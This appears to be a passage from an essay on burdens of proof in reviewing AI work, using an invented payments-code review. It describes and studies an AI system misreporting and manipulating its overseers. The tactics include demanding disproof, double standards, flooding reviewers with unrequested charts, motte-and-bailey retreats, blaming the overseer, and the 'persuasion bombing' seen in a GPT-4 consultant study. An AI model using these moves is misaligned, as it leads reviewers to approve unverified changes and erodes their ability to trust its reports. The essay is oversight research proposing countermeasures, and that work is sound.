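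With that strategy, people catch a model's errors only where they already know better. As models improve, a smaller share of their errors will be of that kind, so the detection rate may fall even while the answers get better. Recchia and colleagues likewise expect the human advantage to shrink as models become more capable. They also cite experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which AI advisers had instructions to argue for the wrong answer in some cases. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

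In the payments review, an engineer who knows that yen amounts have no decimal places may catch an error that a more confident but less informed reviewer would miss. A review that finds nothing is therefore little evidence that the work is correct unless we know how often the reviewer catches errors of the same kind.

### When the reviewer argues from ignorance

The reviewer who says "You haven't proved that the change is safe, so it isn't" is relying on another failed search, in this case for a proof. Let *d* be the probability that the AI system would produce a convincing proof if the change were sound, and *g* the probability that it would produce one if the change were faulty. When no proof arrives,

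odds that the change is sound = odds before × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *g*)

Suppose the reviewer demands proof that no invoice will ever cause a wrong payment. The system might have only a 20 percent chance of producing that proof even if the change is sound. If it could never produce a convincing proof for a faulty change, its failure lowers the probability that the change is sound from 0.8 to about 0.76. The reviewer can still block the release because 0.76 is below the threshold, but calling the change "unsafe" would be inaccurate, since it is probably fine.

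If the reviewer asks for one passing yen test, which takes a few minutes to run, the system should be able to provide it for 95 percent of sound changes. If a faulty change would never pass, and no passing test has arrived by the next morning, the probability that the change is sound drops from 0.8 to about 0.17. The reviewer has good reason to suspect a fault, though not yet an example of a wrong payment. The suspicion would be weaker if the test server had been down overnight, since even a sound change might then have no test result.

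As with retractions, a failure to produce a proof is not evidence either way if it is equally likely for sound and faulty changes. A very persuasive system may be able to argue equally well for both, so the reviewer should ask for a test that a faulty change is unlikely to pass, such as a payment of 5,000 yen that a separate tool compares with the bank's own figure.

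## Ways an AI system can avoid its burden

An AI system with no yen test to offer can still reply to the reviewer, and some replies make the missing test easy to forget. These replies don't relieve the system of its burden of persuasion, since only the tactical burden passes back and forth during an exchange. But a reviewer who has read three confident answers may act as though the burden of persuasion had moved, and the company may then release a change that nobody has shown to be safe.

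### Five moves and what they resemble

The table lists five ways an AI system can avoid its burden of proof. Each resembles a reply the system is entitled to give, so a reviewer can't tell the two apart by tone.

| Move | In the payments review | A legitimate reply that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding a disproof | "My tests pass, so show me an invoice that the program gets wrong." | "You said the program miscalculates yen. Which invoice shows that?" |
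| Holding the objection to a higher standard than the claim | "You would need a full audit to show that yen is a problem. My three euro tests show that it isn't." | "The file you opened belongs to last month's version, so it tells us nothing about this change." |
| Flooding the exchange with unrequested support | "Here are 14 charts on test speed, code quality and payment volumes." | "Here are 40 yen invoices. The first three cover every rounding rule." |
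| Retreating to a weaker claim and later returning to the stronger one | "I only meant that the tests pass." An hour later, in the release note: "This change is safe to release." | "I withdraw 'safe to release'. I claim only that dollar payments are correct, and I have changed the release note." |
| Blaming the overseer for missing information | "You never told me that some suppliers bill in yen." | "I can't open the Japanese supplier's contract. I need its rounding rule before I can say whether the change is safe." |

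An AI system *demands a disproof* when it asks the overseer to show that its claim is false, although the overseer has only questioned it. The demand is fair if the overseer has asserted that the claim is false, for example by saying that a program miscalculates amounts in yen. The system may also cite a search that found no fault but probably would have if there were one.

A *double standard* is harder to spot because unequal standards are sometimes right, such as when delay is the worse mistake. A standard that appears only after the objection is a warning sign. With the company's threshold of 0.9, a doubt is strong enough if it leaves more than a 10 percent chance of a fault. If the system replies, "There is only a one-in-five chance that yen payments go wrong," it concedes that the change falls short of the threshold. The reviewer can also check whether the system holds its own evidence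 to the same standard. If it dismisses three test files without yen invoices as too small a sample, its own three euro tests are also too few.

*Flooding* means answering a question with so much material on other points that the reviewer loses track of whether the answer is there. Debaters call a spoken version the Gish gallop. If only the strongest argument on each side counts, the extra material shouldn't change the result, but it still takes the reviewer's time. Some questions need long answers, so length alone doesn't make a reply evasive. The reviewer can ask which item shows that yen payments are correct. If the system names item 31 and that item does show it, the reply was badly organized but not evasive.

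In the fourth move, which takes place over several messages, the AI system narrows a claim when challenged and later returns to the stronger claim without new evidence, often in a different document. This is often called a *motte and bailey*, after a type of castle with a strong tower and a weaker courtyard. Narrowing a claim under challenge is good practice in itself, but a reviewer who won the concession in the chat may not notice that the word "safe" is still in the release note. Copying the narrower claim into the approval form helps, because the engineer who releases the change will read it there.

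*Blaming the overseer* means responding to a gap in the evidence by saying the reviewer failed to supply something. Sometimes the complaint is accurate, as when only the reviewer can open a contract, but it still doesn't support the claim. For example, if a system calls a change safe and then complains that it wasn't told which currencies the company pays in, the complaint weakens the claim by showing that the system had no good grounds for it. A request for missing information is legitimate if the system specifies what it needs and leaves the claim open until it gets it.

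### What happened when consultants pushed back

Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg and colleagues examined exchanges of this kind in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers tracked 72 Boston Consulting Group employees using GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The consultants had to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to State of AI, a consultant's website, they worked from financial data and interview notes, and the researchers deliberately chose a problem beyond GPT-4's ability.

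The researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all. The consultants tested the model's recommendations by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies, and proposing alternatives. State of AI reports that the researchers then identified 14 tactics in the model's replies and grouped them under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal.

The model appealed to credibility in ways such as apologizing, making a show of effort, and correcting a detail while keeping its conclusion. It appealed to logic with material such as tables nobody had asked for, comparisons between options, and economic indicators. It appealed to emotion by praising the consultants, echoing their wording, and writing about what "we" would achieve.

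Walsh describes three stages as the consultants kept questioning the model:

1. The model recommended its original choice more forcefully and added a large volume of statistics and other supporting information.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered them, and gave new assurances of effort and transparency. Its conclusion stayed the same.
3. If the questions continued, it drew on a wider range of tactics, combining claims about its credibility with more reasoning and more efforts to build rapport. Walsh compares the result to a sales pitch.

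The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". In the payments review, the system might answer a first question about yen with a page on how many tests passed. It might answer a second by thanking the reviewer for their careful eye and assuring them that it had checked everything again. After a third, it might do both and add a new summary that still recommends the release and contains no yen test.

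Three of the five moves have close parallels in the study. The publisher's description of *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, mentions large volumes of unrequested data and analysis that could overwhelm the user, which is flooding. Walsh quotes a reply that blames the user: "it seems you did not provide any financial data". State of AI describes the model appearing to concede a point and then restating its original position, which is similar to retreating and returning. These accounts don't list demanding a disproof or applying a double standard, so the study gives no reason to think those two moves are common.

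Other accounts give a different number of participants. Stackpole (2026), in the Harvard Business Review article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, attributes the finding to a study of 244 consultants. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants had nearly 5,000 interactions with GPT-4.

Most likely, 244 people used GPT-4 in the experiment and 72 of them tried to validate its answers. The 4,339 prompts fit this explanation, since they average about 18 per person for 244 people but about 60 for 72, which seems like a lot for one business problem. But none of these accounts explains how the two numbers relate, and Walsh's wording suggests that all the prompts came from the 72. If the 72 were among the 244, about 70 percent of the consultants never tried to validate an answer, which may be a bigger problem for oversight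 than how the model replied to those who did.

### How much the consultant study shows

The study tested only GPT-4, on a single task it was likely to get wrong. It shows that a model can defend a poor recommendation through several rounds of questioning, but not how often that happens on easier work or with current models. Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 is dated and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The second objection seems weaker. One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* describes an experiment with consultants that appears to have used the same problem. Consultants using AI gave less accurate answers than those working without it, so the researchers had some way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

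That comparison doesn't show that persuasion caused the mistakes. One Useful Thing attributes them to inattention, saying that the consultants "fell asleep at the wheel". Consultants who accept the model's first answer without questioning it will also get hard problems wrong, even without any persuasion.

The consultants also chose when to challenge the model and how hard. The researchers observed that the model replied more intensely to stronger challenges, but the people who pressed hardest may have been looking at different answers or asking for different things. Many of the exchanges Walsh describes involved requests for clarification or justification, and a model that responds to such requests with more reasons is doing what the user asked. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning a mild or strong challenge to the same answer.

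A related weakness of the classification is that an appeal to logic can be either a tactic or a good answer. For example, "The yen test compares the payment with the bank's figure, and they match" is an appeal to logic that also answers the reviewer's question. Researchers therefore can't identify evasions just by counting tactics. They also have to judge whether each reply is accurate and addresses the question.

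State of AI describes a finding about the intensity of the model's replies, which doesn't support its conclusion that the consultants who push hardest are the most likely to give in. Testing that conclusion would require comparing the final answers of consultants who pushed hard with those of consultants who didn't.

### Persuasiveness, volume and accuracy

Later experiments recorded people's opinions before and after a conversation, so they could measure changes that the consultant study could not. The largest was reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. They told the models to persuade and gave them different strategies. They compared a sample of a language model's accuracy ratings with those of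 professional fact-checkers, then used that model to rate 466,769 factual claims from the conversations.

Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than facts. Strategies that led models to make more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points.

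Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When instructed to focus on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78 percent were accurate. A conversation therefore contained roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims in the first case, compared with about two in the second.

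The inaccuracies don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors look more like a byproduct of making so many claims. So it is not enough for an overseer to catch false statements. Even if all 14 of the AI system's charts were accurate, the reviewer could still become more confident about yen without having seen any evidence on it.

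The participants were discussing political opinions and had no payment program to protect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models beat standard campaign advertisements. But one of their results contrasts with the finding that instructing models to use information makes them more persuasive, so the link between volume of information and persuasion may depend on the model or the setting.

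Answering questions that have right answers is closer to the reviewer's situation. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 people in the United States for a quiz with two answer choices per question. During the quiz, some participants chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for success, and quiz takers could earn one for accuracy.

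Claude persuaded people more often than the human persuaders did, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. People became more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. A reviewer's finding the system's case convincing is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the system is right.

Newer models can also outperform expert persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the humans could choose their issues, research them in advance, and earn £1,000 bonuses. In the final experiment, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

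In one experiment, coached experts were as persuasive as an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can produce, and how fast. A company could limit the system to 100 words and one piece of evidence per reply, with further material on request. That would make it harder for the system to flood an overseer with information. But the experiment measured persuasiveness, not how well listeners judged the claims, so the company should check that the limit doesn't also remove useful evidence.

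A model can persuade people without recognizing whether its argument is complete. de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had people debate with language models and then tested the models' understanding of those debates. The models swayed participants and audiences, but couldn't show that they understood the quality of an argument or whether it had supporting premises. A payments system with the same weakness could argue fluently that its tests cover conversion without recognizing that this premise is unsupported, so asking it "Have you met your burden of proof?" would be of little use. Encouragingly, people in the study were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved.

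Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasive effects found in studies of AI haven't carried over to ordinary life. Much of the debate on this question concerns elections, where a campaign first has to get voters to talk to a chatbot. A reviewer is already talking to the AI system and has to read its replies, so this obstacle protects them less.

### When persistence is justified

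An AI system should defend a correct answer. Downes makes this point against the consultant study, saying that as a business student he might also defend his approach against a professor's expert judgment. If the payments program handles yen correctly, a system that repeats its conclusion after each challenge is behaving well, and better than one that gives way under repeated challenges, as the models studied by Sokol and colleagues did.

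Standing by a claim, like retracting it, is evidence only if the model does so at different rates for sound and faulty changes. The consultant study had only one hard problem, so it can't provide that comparison. The persuasion experiments don't provide it either, because they measured shifts in the listener's view and not how a model answers a justified challenge.

A company could get the figures and measure retractions in the same trial on known changes, if its engineers also record whether the system produces a yen test that passes against the bank's figures. The rates below are invented.

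| Response to the challenge | Sound changes | Faulty changes | Probability that the change is sound, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stands by its claim | 95% | 90% | 0.81 |
| It produces a passing yen test | 90% | 5% | 0.99 |

A system with these rates defends nearly everything, so its persistence raises the probability by only one percentage point, while the test raises it a great deal. The reviewer can therefore ignore how firmly the system holds its position and check whether each new reply contains evidence that would probably be missing if the change were faulty.

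Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, suggest that companies watch for replies that get longer under scrutiny, confidence that rises after a challenge, and repeated returns to the same conclusion. A system that is right may also show all of these signs, particularly if the reviewer keeps asking. They give the reviewer a better reason to stop chatting and run a test than to conclude that the system is wrong.

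### Whether the system has to intend it

Saying that an AI system "exploits" or "avoids" a burden of proof suggests that the system wants approval and has chosen a way to get it, which the studies don't establish. Even the word "persuasion" may assume too much. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) follows a definition that separates persuasion from other kinds of influence by its intent. The replies in the consultant study had the form of persuasion, but the study leaves open whether there was any intent behind them.

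Some evidence suggests that models use persuasive strategies without being instructed to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models in everyday conversations where persuasion wasn't necessarily called for, and found such strategies in virtually all the conversations, mostly appeals to logic or quantitative evidence. Ordinary explanations also appeal to logic, so the finding is better evidence of how common the style is than of how often it misleads anyone.

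The *Science* study shows how such a tendency could arise through selection. In one condition, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest score. With open-source models, this made conversations more persuasive, but it also increased the number of factual claims and slightly lowered the share that were accurate. The researchers had told the models to persuade, but not to make more claims or be less careful. Training that rewards users' approval could favor the same kind of reply even without an instruction to persuade.

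Hila Lifshitz, a coauthor of the consultant study, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are "designed for adoption and stickiness". This may be true, but conversation records can't show what the designers intended, or even which part of the training produced the replies.

The AI system's intent doesn't affect the decision about the release. If nothing supports the claim for yen, the claim fails, whether the system offered the 14 charts deliberately or out of habit. Burdens of proof therefore have an advantage over remedies that depend on a speaker's motives. *New sources of inaccuracy* points out that fact-checking and similar measures often assume an intentional communicator, and argues that they are insufficient for AI output without one.

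Intent would affect what the company does next. If the behavior is a trained tendency, tests on old changes should reveal it, and limiting the length of replies might be enough to stop it. If the system is pursuing approval, it might answer well whenever it recognizes a test, or switch to another of the five moves once the limit prevents flooding. The company can check for this by comparing replies in real reviews with those in tests, and by seeing whether blocking one move makes another more frequent.

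### Checking outside the conversation

According to Walsh, Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking an AI system's claims outside the chat. They say companies should train employees to recognize persuasive tactics, encourage them to check facts elsewhere, and have them ask for neutral, academic replies. They also recommend that companies run separate models, which they call "judge agents", to criticize the first model's output. Walsh's account includes no test of these remedies, so they have to be judged on other evidence and on how they would work.

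Checking elsewhere clearly helps, because the system's arguments can't change what the program pays on a yen invoice. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't let their quiz takers search the web, so the experiment shows how people do when, unlike most reviewers, they can't check anything.

Checking a claim outside the chat is not enough, since people in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident even in wrong answers after researching them online. The check also has to be independent of the system, and reading a test report that the system wrote is effectively the same as reading its claims in the chat.

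The reviewer should also write down the question before reading the reply. Someone who reads 14 charts on test speed may check them, find them accurate, and approve the release. If they have written down "Does the program pay 5,000 yen correctly?", they are more likely to notice that the charts don't answer it.

Asking for neutral replies should reduce flattery and false confidence. But a reviewer who asks for "more facts and evidence" may get something like the information-heavy replies in the *Science* experiments, which were more persuasive and less accurate. Those models also had instructions to persuade, so the effect in a review may be smaller. Asking for one specific item, such as the yen test and the source of its expected amount, avoids the problem.

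Training people to recognize the tactics helps for a similar reason, if it reminds them to return to the question. It could also mislead them, since a system may apologize or praise the reviewer and still be right about the code.

A separate critic model can read all 30 files while the reviewer reads ten, and it has no earlier answer to defend. How much it adds depends on how many errors it finds that the reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer catches 30 percent of errors, the critic catches 50 percent, and neither raises false alarms. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 65 percent, and a clean result from both raises the probability that the change is sound from 0.8 to about 0.92, which passes the company's threshold. If the critic catches every error the reviewer catches, together they catch only 50 percent, and the probability rises to about 0.89, which does not pass.

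A second copy of the model that wrote the code may share its blind spots, so a different model is a better critic. The critic may also have the weakness that de Wynter and Yuan found. Engineers who test the critic with planted errors should include some faults that the first model has defended in conversation, since the critic is meant to catch those.

If the company gives the critic the whole conversation, the critic sees the same charts and assurances as the reviewer, which may influence its verdict. The critic should instead start from the code, the test files and the claim that needs support.

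A critic model can also produce more text than the reviewer can check. If it returns three pages of possible concerns, the reviewer has to choose between two fluent models with no better grounds than before. The company should instead ask the critic for an invoice that the program would get wrong if the critic is right. The reviewer can then run the program on that invoice.

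## Dialogue rules for settling who must prove what

Asking a critic model for an invoice works because it limits what counts as an answer. A company can similarly limit the whole exchange by giving it formal rules, which argumentation theorists call a *dialogue system*. Prakken describes three core kinds of rule. The protocol lists the moves each party may make at each point, the effect rules determine how a move changes the parties' commitments, and the outcome rules decide the result. A burden of proof needs all three, because the protocol requires someone to answer a challenge, the effect rules establish which claims are open to challenge, and the outcome rules make one side lose if no adequate answer comes.

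### Hamblin's Why-Because system

The philosopher Charles Hamblin built a small system of this kind in his 1970 book *Fallacies*. Walton (2011) explains and extends it in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*. Two parties, White and Black, take turns, starting with White. A party can assert a statement, retract one by saying "no commitment", ask whether the other party thinks certain statements are true, ask "Why A?", or ask the other party to resolve a contradiction.

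After every move, the dialogue system updates a record of each party's commitments. A party is committed to what it says, what it agrees to, and what clearly follows from either. Commitment is not the same as belief, so the reviewer can hold the AI system to the statement "the tests cover currency conversion" without deciding whether it believes anything.

The rule closest to a burden of proof governs replies to the question "Why A?" As Walton states it, the other party must assert A, say "no commitment A", or offer a statement B together with "if B, then A". The last option makes evasion harder. If an AI system answered "Why are yen payments correct?" with 14 charts, it would also have to assert that, if the charts are accurate, yen payments are correct. That assertion would be on the record, and the reviewer could challenge it.

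The option of simply asserting A is a weakness of the rule, and Walton notes that it makes the rule different from an ordinary burden of proof. Hamblin's system lets a party ask "why" about a statement the other party never made, so the other party may need to say whether it is committed to that statement. Hamblin considered, but didn't make mandatory, a stricter rule under which a party may ask "Why A?" only if the other party is committed to A and the questioner is not.

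Hamblin's parties also argue in deductive logic, which is too strict for most real disputes. For example, passing tests don't logically guarantee that a change is safe. Walton therefore allows arguments with exceptions, such as "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies", which fails if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. He also gives the parties a list of common knowledge, fixed at the start, that nobody has to prove and nobody can retract. A stricter version forbids challenges to anything on the list.

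### The case of the garden rake

Walton tests the system on a dispute between Alfred, who says Bob stole Kathy's garden rake, and Dana, who says he didn't. The table also shows the effect of each move.

| Move | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Dana asks why Alfred thinks Bob stole the rake. | Alfred has to respond. |
| 2. Alfred says that Bob took it from Kathy's yard. | Alfred is committed to this too. |
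| 3. Dana asks why Alfred thinks so. | Alfred has to respond again. |
| 4. Alfred says that Mary saw Bob take it. | Alfred has a witness, and is committed to what she saw. |
| 5. Dana says that Mary has lied in the past. | Dana is committed to this, and Alfred's evidence is weaker. |
| 6. Alfred asks why Dana thinks Bob did *not* steal the rake. | Dana has to respond, and the point about Mary goes unanswered. |
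| 7. Dana says that Bob has a bill of sale showing he bought the rake. | If this is true, Bob owns the rake and can't have stolen it. |

At move 6, Alfred could have argued that Mary's past lies are no reason to doubt her now, or asked Dana to prove that Mary had lied. Instead he tried to shift the burden of proof, which backfired because it let Dana present the strongest argument in the exchange. If Dana had not had a bill of sale, a careless listener might have thought that Alfred had won, even though his only evidence was the word of a witness accused of lying.

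Alfred's question was legitimate even under Hamblin's stricter rule, because Dana had claimed that Bob didn't steal the rake. If Dana had only expressed doubt, Alfred would have had no commitment to ask about. In the payments review, a record of commitments would likewise show whether a demand for disproof is fair.

The example also shows that rules for individual moves aren't enough. The rule about replies applies only to why-questions, and Dana's remark about Mary was an assertion, so Alfred was free to change the subject. Somebody therefore has to consider the unanswered objection at the end. In Walton's system, the parties set an overall burden and standard of proof at the opening stage and use them at the closing stage to decide who won. Walton thinks it might be fair to hold Alfred to a higher standard because Alfred has accused someone of theft, but Dana would win even if the standard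 were simply that the stronger argument wins.

Hahn and Oaksford question whether each claim needs its own burden of proof, since a party that leaves a claim unsupported already risks failing to persuade. This objection is reasonable when the listener notices the missing support, but it is weaker for AI oversight, because the experiments on persuasion suggest that a fluent reply can convince people even when it is wrong. Requiring a reply and keeping a written record make it easier to see that the support is missing.

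### Arguments about the burden

The parties may also disagree about who has the burden. *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* (Prakken, Reed and Walton, 2005) extends a dialogue protocol to cover such disagreements. It examines cases in which the burden might shift, including arguments from rules with exceptions and arguments from mere presumptions. According to Prakken and Sartor's *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, the protocol allows a party whose claim has been challenged to challenge the challenge. The parties then hold a second dialogue, or *metadialogue*, about whether someone must support the claim or its negation.

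Prakken and colleagues show that these disputes are often about the exact form of a rule. Suppose the AI system says that the company's rule is "a tested change may go out unless its tests omit a currency", while the reviewer says it is "a change may go out if its tests cover every currency". The first version treats missing coverage as an exception and the second treats coverage as a premise, so they differ in who must produce evidence when nobody knows what the tests cover. The parties could settle this by reading the rule if whoever wrote it chose the words with the burden of proof in mind.

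Walton proposes five requirements for handling disputes about the burden:

1. The parties set the burden for the whole dispute at the confrontation stage, when they establish what they disagree about.
2. They have ways to resolve disputes about the burden at all four stages of the discussion: confrontation, opening, argumentation and closing.
3. These matter most in the argumentation stage, where the burden often shifts with each move.
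4. The burden set at the start partly governs those shifts.
5. The theory makes clear how the burden of proof relates to the act of presuming something.

The fourth requirement prevents a series of good replies from changing who has to prove the main claim. The fifth matters if the company presumes that tested changes are safe. Unless the company says which burden this presumption shifts, each side can interpret it in its own favor.

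Prakken and Sartor provide a logic for deciding who has the burden of persuasion when that is itself in dispute. It is a game between a plaintiff and a defendant, in which a tie on an issue goes against the player with the burden. If one player relies on a tie, the other can argue that the first player has the burden on that issue. If that argument succeeds, a tie is not enough for the first player to win the issue.

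In the payments review, the AI system is like the plaintiff, which by default has the burden on its main claim unless it justifies an argument to the contrary. If the evidence on whether the system's tests cover yen is balanced, the reviewer can argue that the system has the burden on coverage and needs stronger evidence. The logic never gives both players a burden of persuasion on the same issue, whereas the pragma-dialectical rule requires each party to defend its own standpoint.

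An Italian case shows how much can depend on such an argument. Under a 1909 statute, archaeological items found in Italy belong to the state, but people could keep items found earlier. The authorities prosecuted a Mr. L. for possessing archaeological items, which he said were dug up before 1909 and passed to him by inheritance. Nobody could establish the date, and the criminal court acquitted him because "absolute uncertainty remained concerning the time of the unearthing".

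The state then sued him for the items. The civil courts held that he had to prove the early date, and in 2006 he lost in Italy's highest court of appeal. In Prakken and Sartor's reconstruction, the constitutional presumption of innocence outranked any ordinary rule that would have put the burden on him in the criminal case. The presumption didn't help him in the civil case because he no longer faced a conviction.

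### Regress and the question of who rules

An argument about who bears the burden of proof can lead to a second one. Suppose the company's handbook says that nobody may release a change to supplier payments until someone has shown it to be safe, but also that reviewers must justify blocking an urgent fix. The AI system relies on the second rule. The reviewer says the first rule is newer and replaces the second, and the system disputes the dates. Someone then has to decide who must prove the dates.

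Krabbe's *Metadialogues* (2002) asks whether anything can stop the regress in which a discussion about rules may lead to a discussion about the rules for that discussion, and so on. Prakken and Sartor allow such debates to nest any number of times, but their game still ends because they assume a finite set of arguments and restrict repetition. They don't intend it as a model of real conversation, and an AI system can keep writing new arguments for as long as someone will read them. A company therefore needs a fixed limit, or a person whose ruling ends the dispute.

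*Metadialogues* also raises a problem of fairness. Each party should be able to object to an incorrect move, but the other needs protection against quibbling. Krabbe suggests that a party guilty of a fallacy should pay the costs of the metadialogue, as a kind of fine. An AI system has no money to lose, but the company could instead refuse to hear a second objection about the burden of proof from a party whose first one failed. This would also limit how much of the reviewer's time the system could take.

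In a trial, the judge decides who must prove what. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) gives this third party a formal role that includes ruling on the burden of proof. The payments review has no such third party, and a reviewer who also rules on the burden can win every dispute about it.

Letting the reviewer decide disputes about the burden does little harm when the reviewer is too strict with one change, since the reviewer may stop the release anyway. A tired reviewer could do more damage by ruling that the burden has shifted and approving the change. A release manager with no stake in the deadline would be a better judge of these disputes, while the reviewer still evaluates the evidence. If the team is too small for that, the reviewer could apply the written rule, and someone outside the team could later check a sample of the rulings. An AI system should not rule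 on its own burden, and neither should a second copy of the same model, which would hardly be neutral.

### A protocol for the payments review

The following protocol is an untested illustration that adapts ideas from these systems to the payments review:

1. **Fix the burden first.** Before the review, the company writes down which claim the system must prove, to what standard and by when. It also names someone to settle any dispute about the burden with a single ruling.
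2. **Support or retract.** A party that has made a claim must answer a challenge to it by supporting the claim or withdrawing it. Both parties' claims go on a record.
3. **A demand for disproof is not support.** Either party may ask for proof of a claim on the other's record, but asking doesn't answer a challenge to its own claim.
4. **A repeated question needs a new reason.** Once a challenge has received an answer with support, the challenger can raise it again only by giving a reason to doubt that support.
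5. **An unresolved issue has a loser.** If an issue is still open at the deadline, it goes against the party with the burden of persuasion.

Suppose the system has until 6 p.m. to prove that the change is safe. To meet the standard, the change must pass a test in each of the six currencies the company uses, with the results checked against the bank's figures.

| Move | Result under the protocol |
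|---|---|
| The system says that the change is safe because its tests cover all six currencies. | Both claims go on the record. |
| The reviewer asks which tests show this. | The system must support the claim about coverage or retract it. |
| The system replies that the reviewer hasn't named a currency that fails. | This isn't support, and the reviewer has claimed no fault. The question stays open. |
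| The system retracts "all six" and shows passing tests in five. It can't test yen until the bank sends its figures tomorrow. | The record now says that the tests cover five currencies. |
| The reviewer asks why the euro test shows anything. The system points to the bank's figures, and the reviewer asks again. | The reviewer needs a new reason. |
| The reviewer notices that the euro figures are a year old. | This is a new reason. The system produces the current figures, which match. |
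| The system says that the handbook lets reviewers block only faulty changes, so the reviewer must prove a fault in yen. | This is a dispute about the burden. The release manager rules that the burden stays with the system. |
| At 6 p.m. there is still no yen test. | "Safe to release" fails, and the record says "not shown for yen". |

The reviewer can now wait for the bank's figures or release the change for the other five currencies. The record also makes it harder to return to the stronger claim later, because anyone can see that the system withdrew "all six".

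Each rule has a drawback. Fixing the burden in advance takes work, and the company may choose badly because it can't foresee every case. Krabbe's *On How to Get Beyond the Opening Stage* lists rules, roles and logical principles among the things parties should agree on before they argue. A company can spare its reviewers most of this work by using the same terms for every change of a given kind. But if the old program is paying every supplier twice, the usual terms would favor the wrong choice, so the release manager needs the power to change them.

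The requirement to support or retract a claim doesn't specify how good the support must be. "My analysis found no problem" would count as a reply, and the reviewer would still have to judge it against the standard. The requirement may also push a system that yields easily into retracting correct claims. The record should therefore show whether the system gave a reason for a retraction, because a retraction without one is weak evidence that the claim was wrong.

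If the company applied the rule about disproof too broadly, it would lose useful evidence. When a search would probably have found a fault and didn't, that supports the claim, so the system must be free to cite such searches and say how often they succeed. It can also help for the system to ask which invoices worry the reviewer, as long as its claim remains unsettled in the meantime.

Limiting repeated questions saves time but can silence a reviewer who senses that an answer is wrong but can't yet say why. The limit also restrains the reviewer more than the AI system, which can produce new reasons with almost no effort. A reviewer who has run out of questions can still reject the claim for not meeting the standard.

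The deadline blocks some sound changes, and it may have done so here because the bank's figures were late. It also rewards a reviewer for raising a serious doubt at 5:55. An earlier deadline for new challenges would be fairer to the developers, but the company shouldn't ignore a real fault because someone found it late. The reviewer could still block the release after the earlier deadline by giving evidence of a fault.

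Software could keep the record and flag open questions, but it would have trouble classifying replies. In Hamblin's system every move comes with a label, whereas an ordinary paragraph may contain a concession, a new claim and a demand for disproof. A language model could label the parts, but it would make some errors. The reviewer should be able to correct the labels, because if the software counted a demand for disproof as support, it would close a question nobody had answered.

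### Systems that people can question

*Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, by Berman, describes MindTone, a 2024 browser game in which players guess whether a person is introverted or extraverted from their taste in music. A chatbot offers its own prediction. If the player asks why, the chatbot cites the fact that most strongly supports it, for example that the person likes high-energy music. If the player doesn't see the connection, the chatbot adds the general rule that people who like such music are more likely to be introverted.

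The chatbot can do this because its predictions come from a simple statistical model. The model multiplies each feature of the person's music by a weight it has learned from data and adds up the results:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + ... + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ

Here each *x* measures how far the person is above or below average on one feature, each *b* is a learned weight, and *b*₀ is a constant. The prediction is "extraverted" if the score is positive and "introverted" otherwise. In an invented example, the constant is zero, energy has a weight of −0.4, and the person is 1.5 units above average on energy, so energy contributes −0.6. If danceability contributes −0.3 and no other feature contributes, the score is −0.9. Both features support "introverted", and the chatbot cites energy first because its contribution is larger in magnitude. The general rule comes from the sign of the weight.

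The reasons therefore reflect how the model made its prediction, though the rule it learned may still be wrong about people. Berman argues that this isn't possible with more complex models such as deep neural networks, because common explanation methods identify important features without giving a general rule that connects them to the conclusion. The AI system in the payments review is presumably one of these complex models. MindTone uses a language model, GPT-4, only to translate the player's questions into formal moves.

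Berman knew of no data showing that this kind of argument improves decisions people make with AI, and cited earlier findings that explanations can lead people to rely too much on AI or make no difference to their accuracy. He suggested it might help because a user who sees the general rule can reject it as implausible or judge that it doesn't fit the case.

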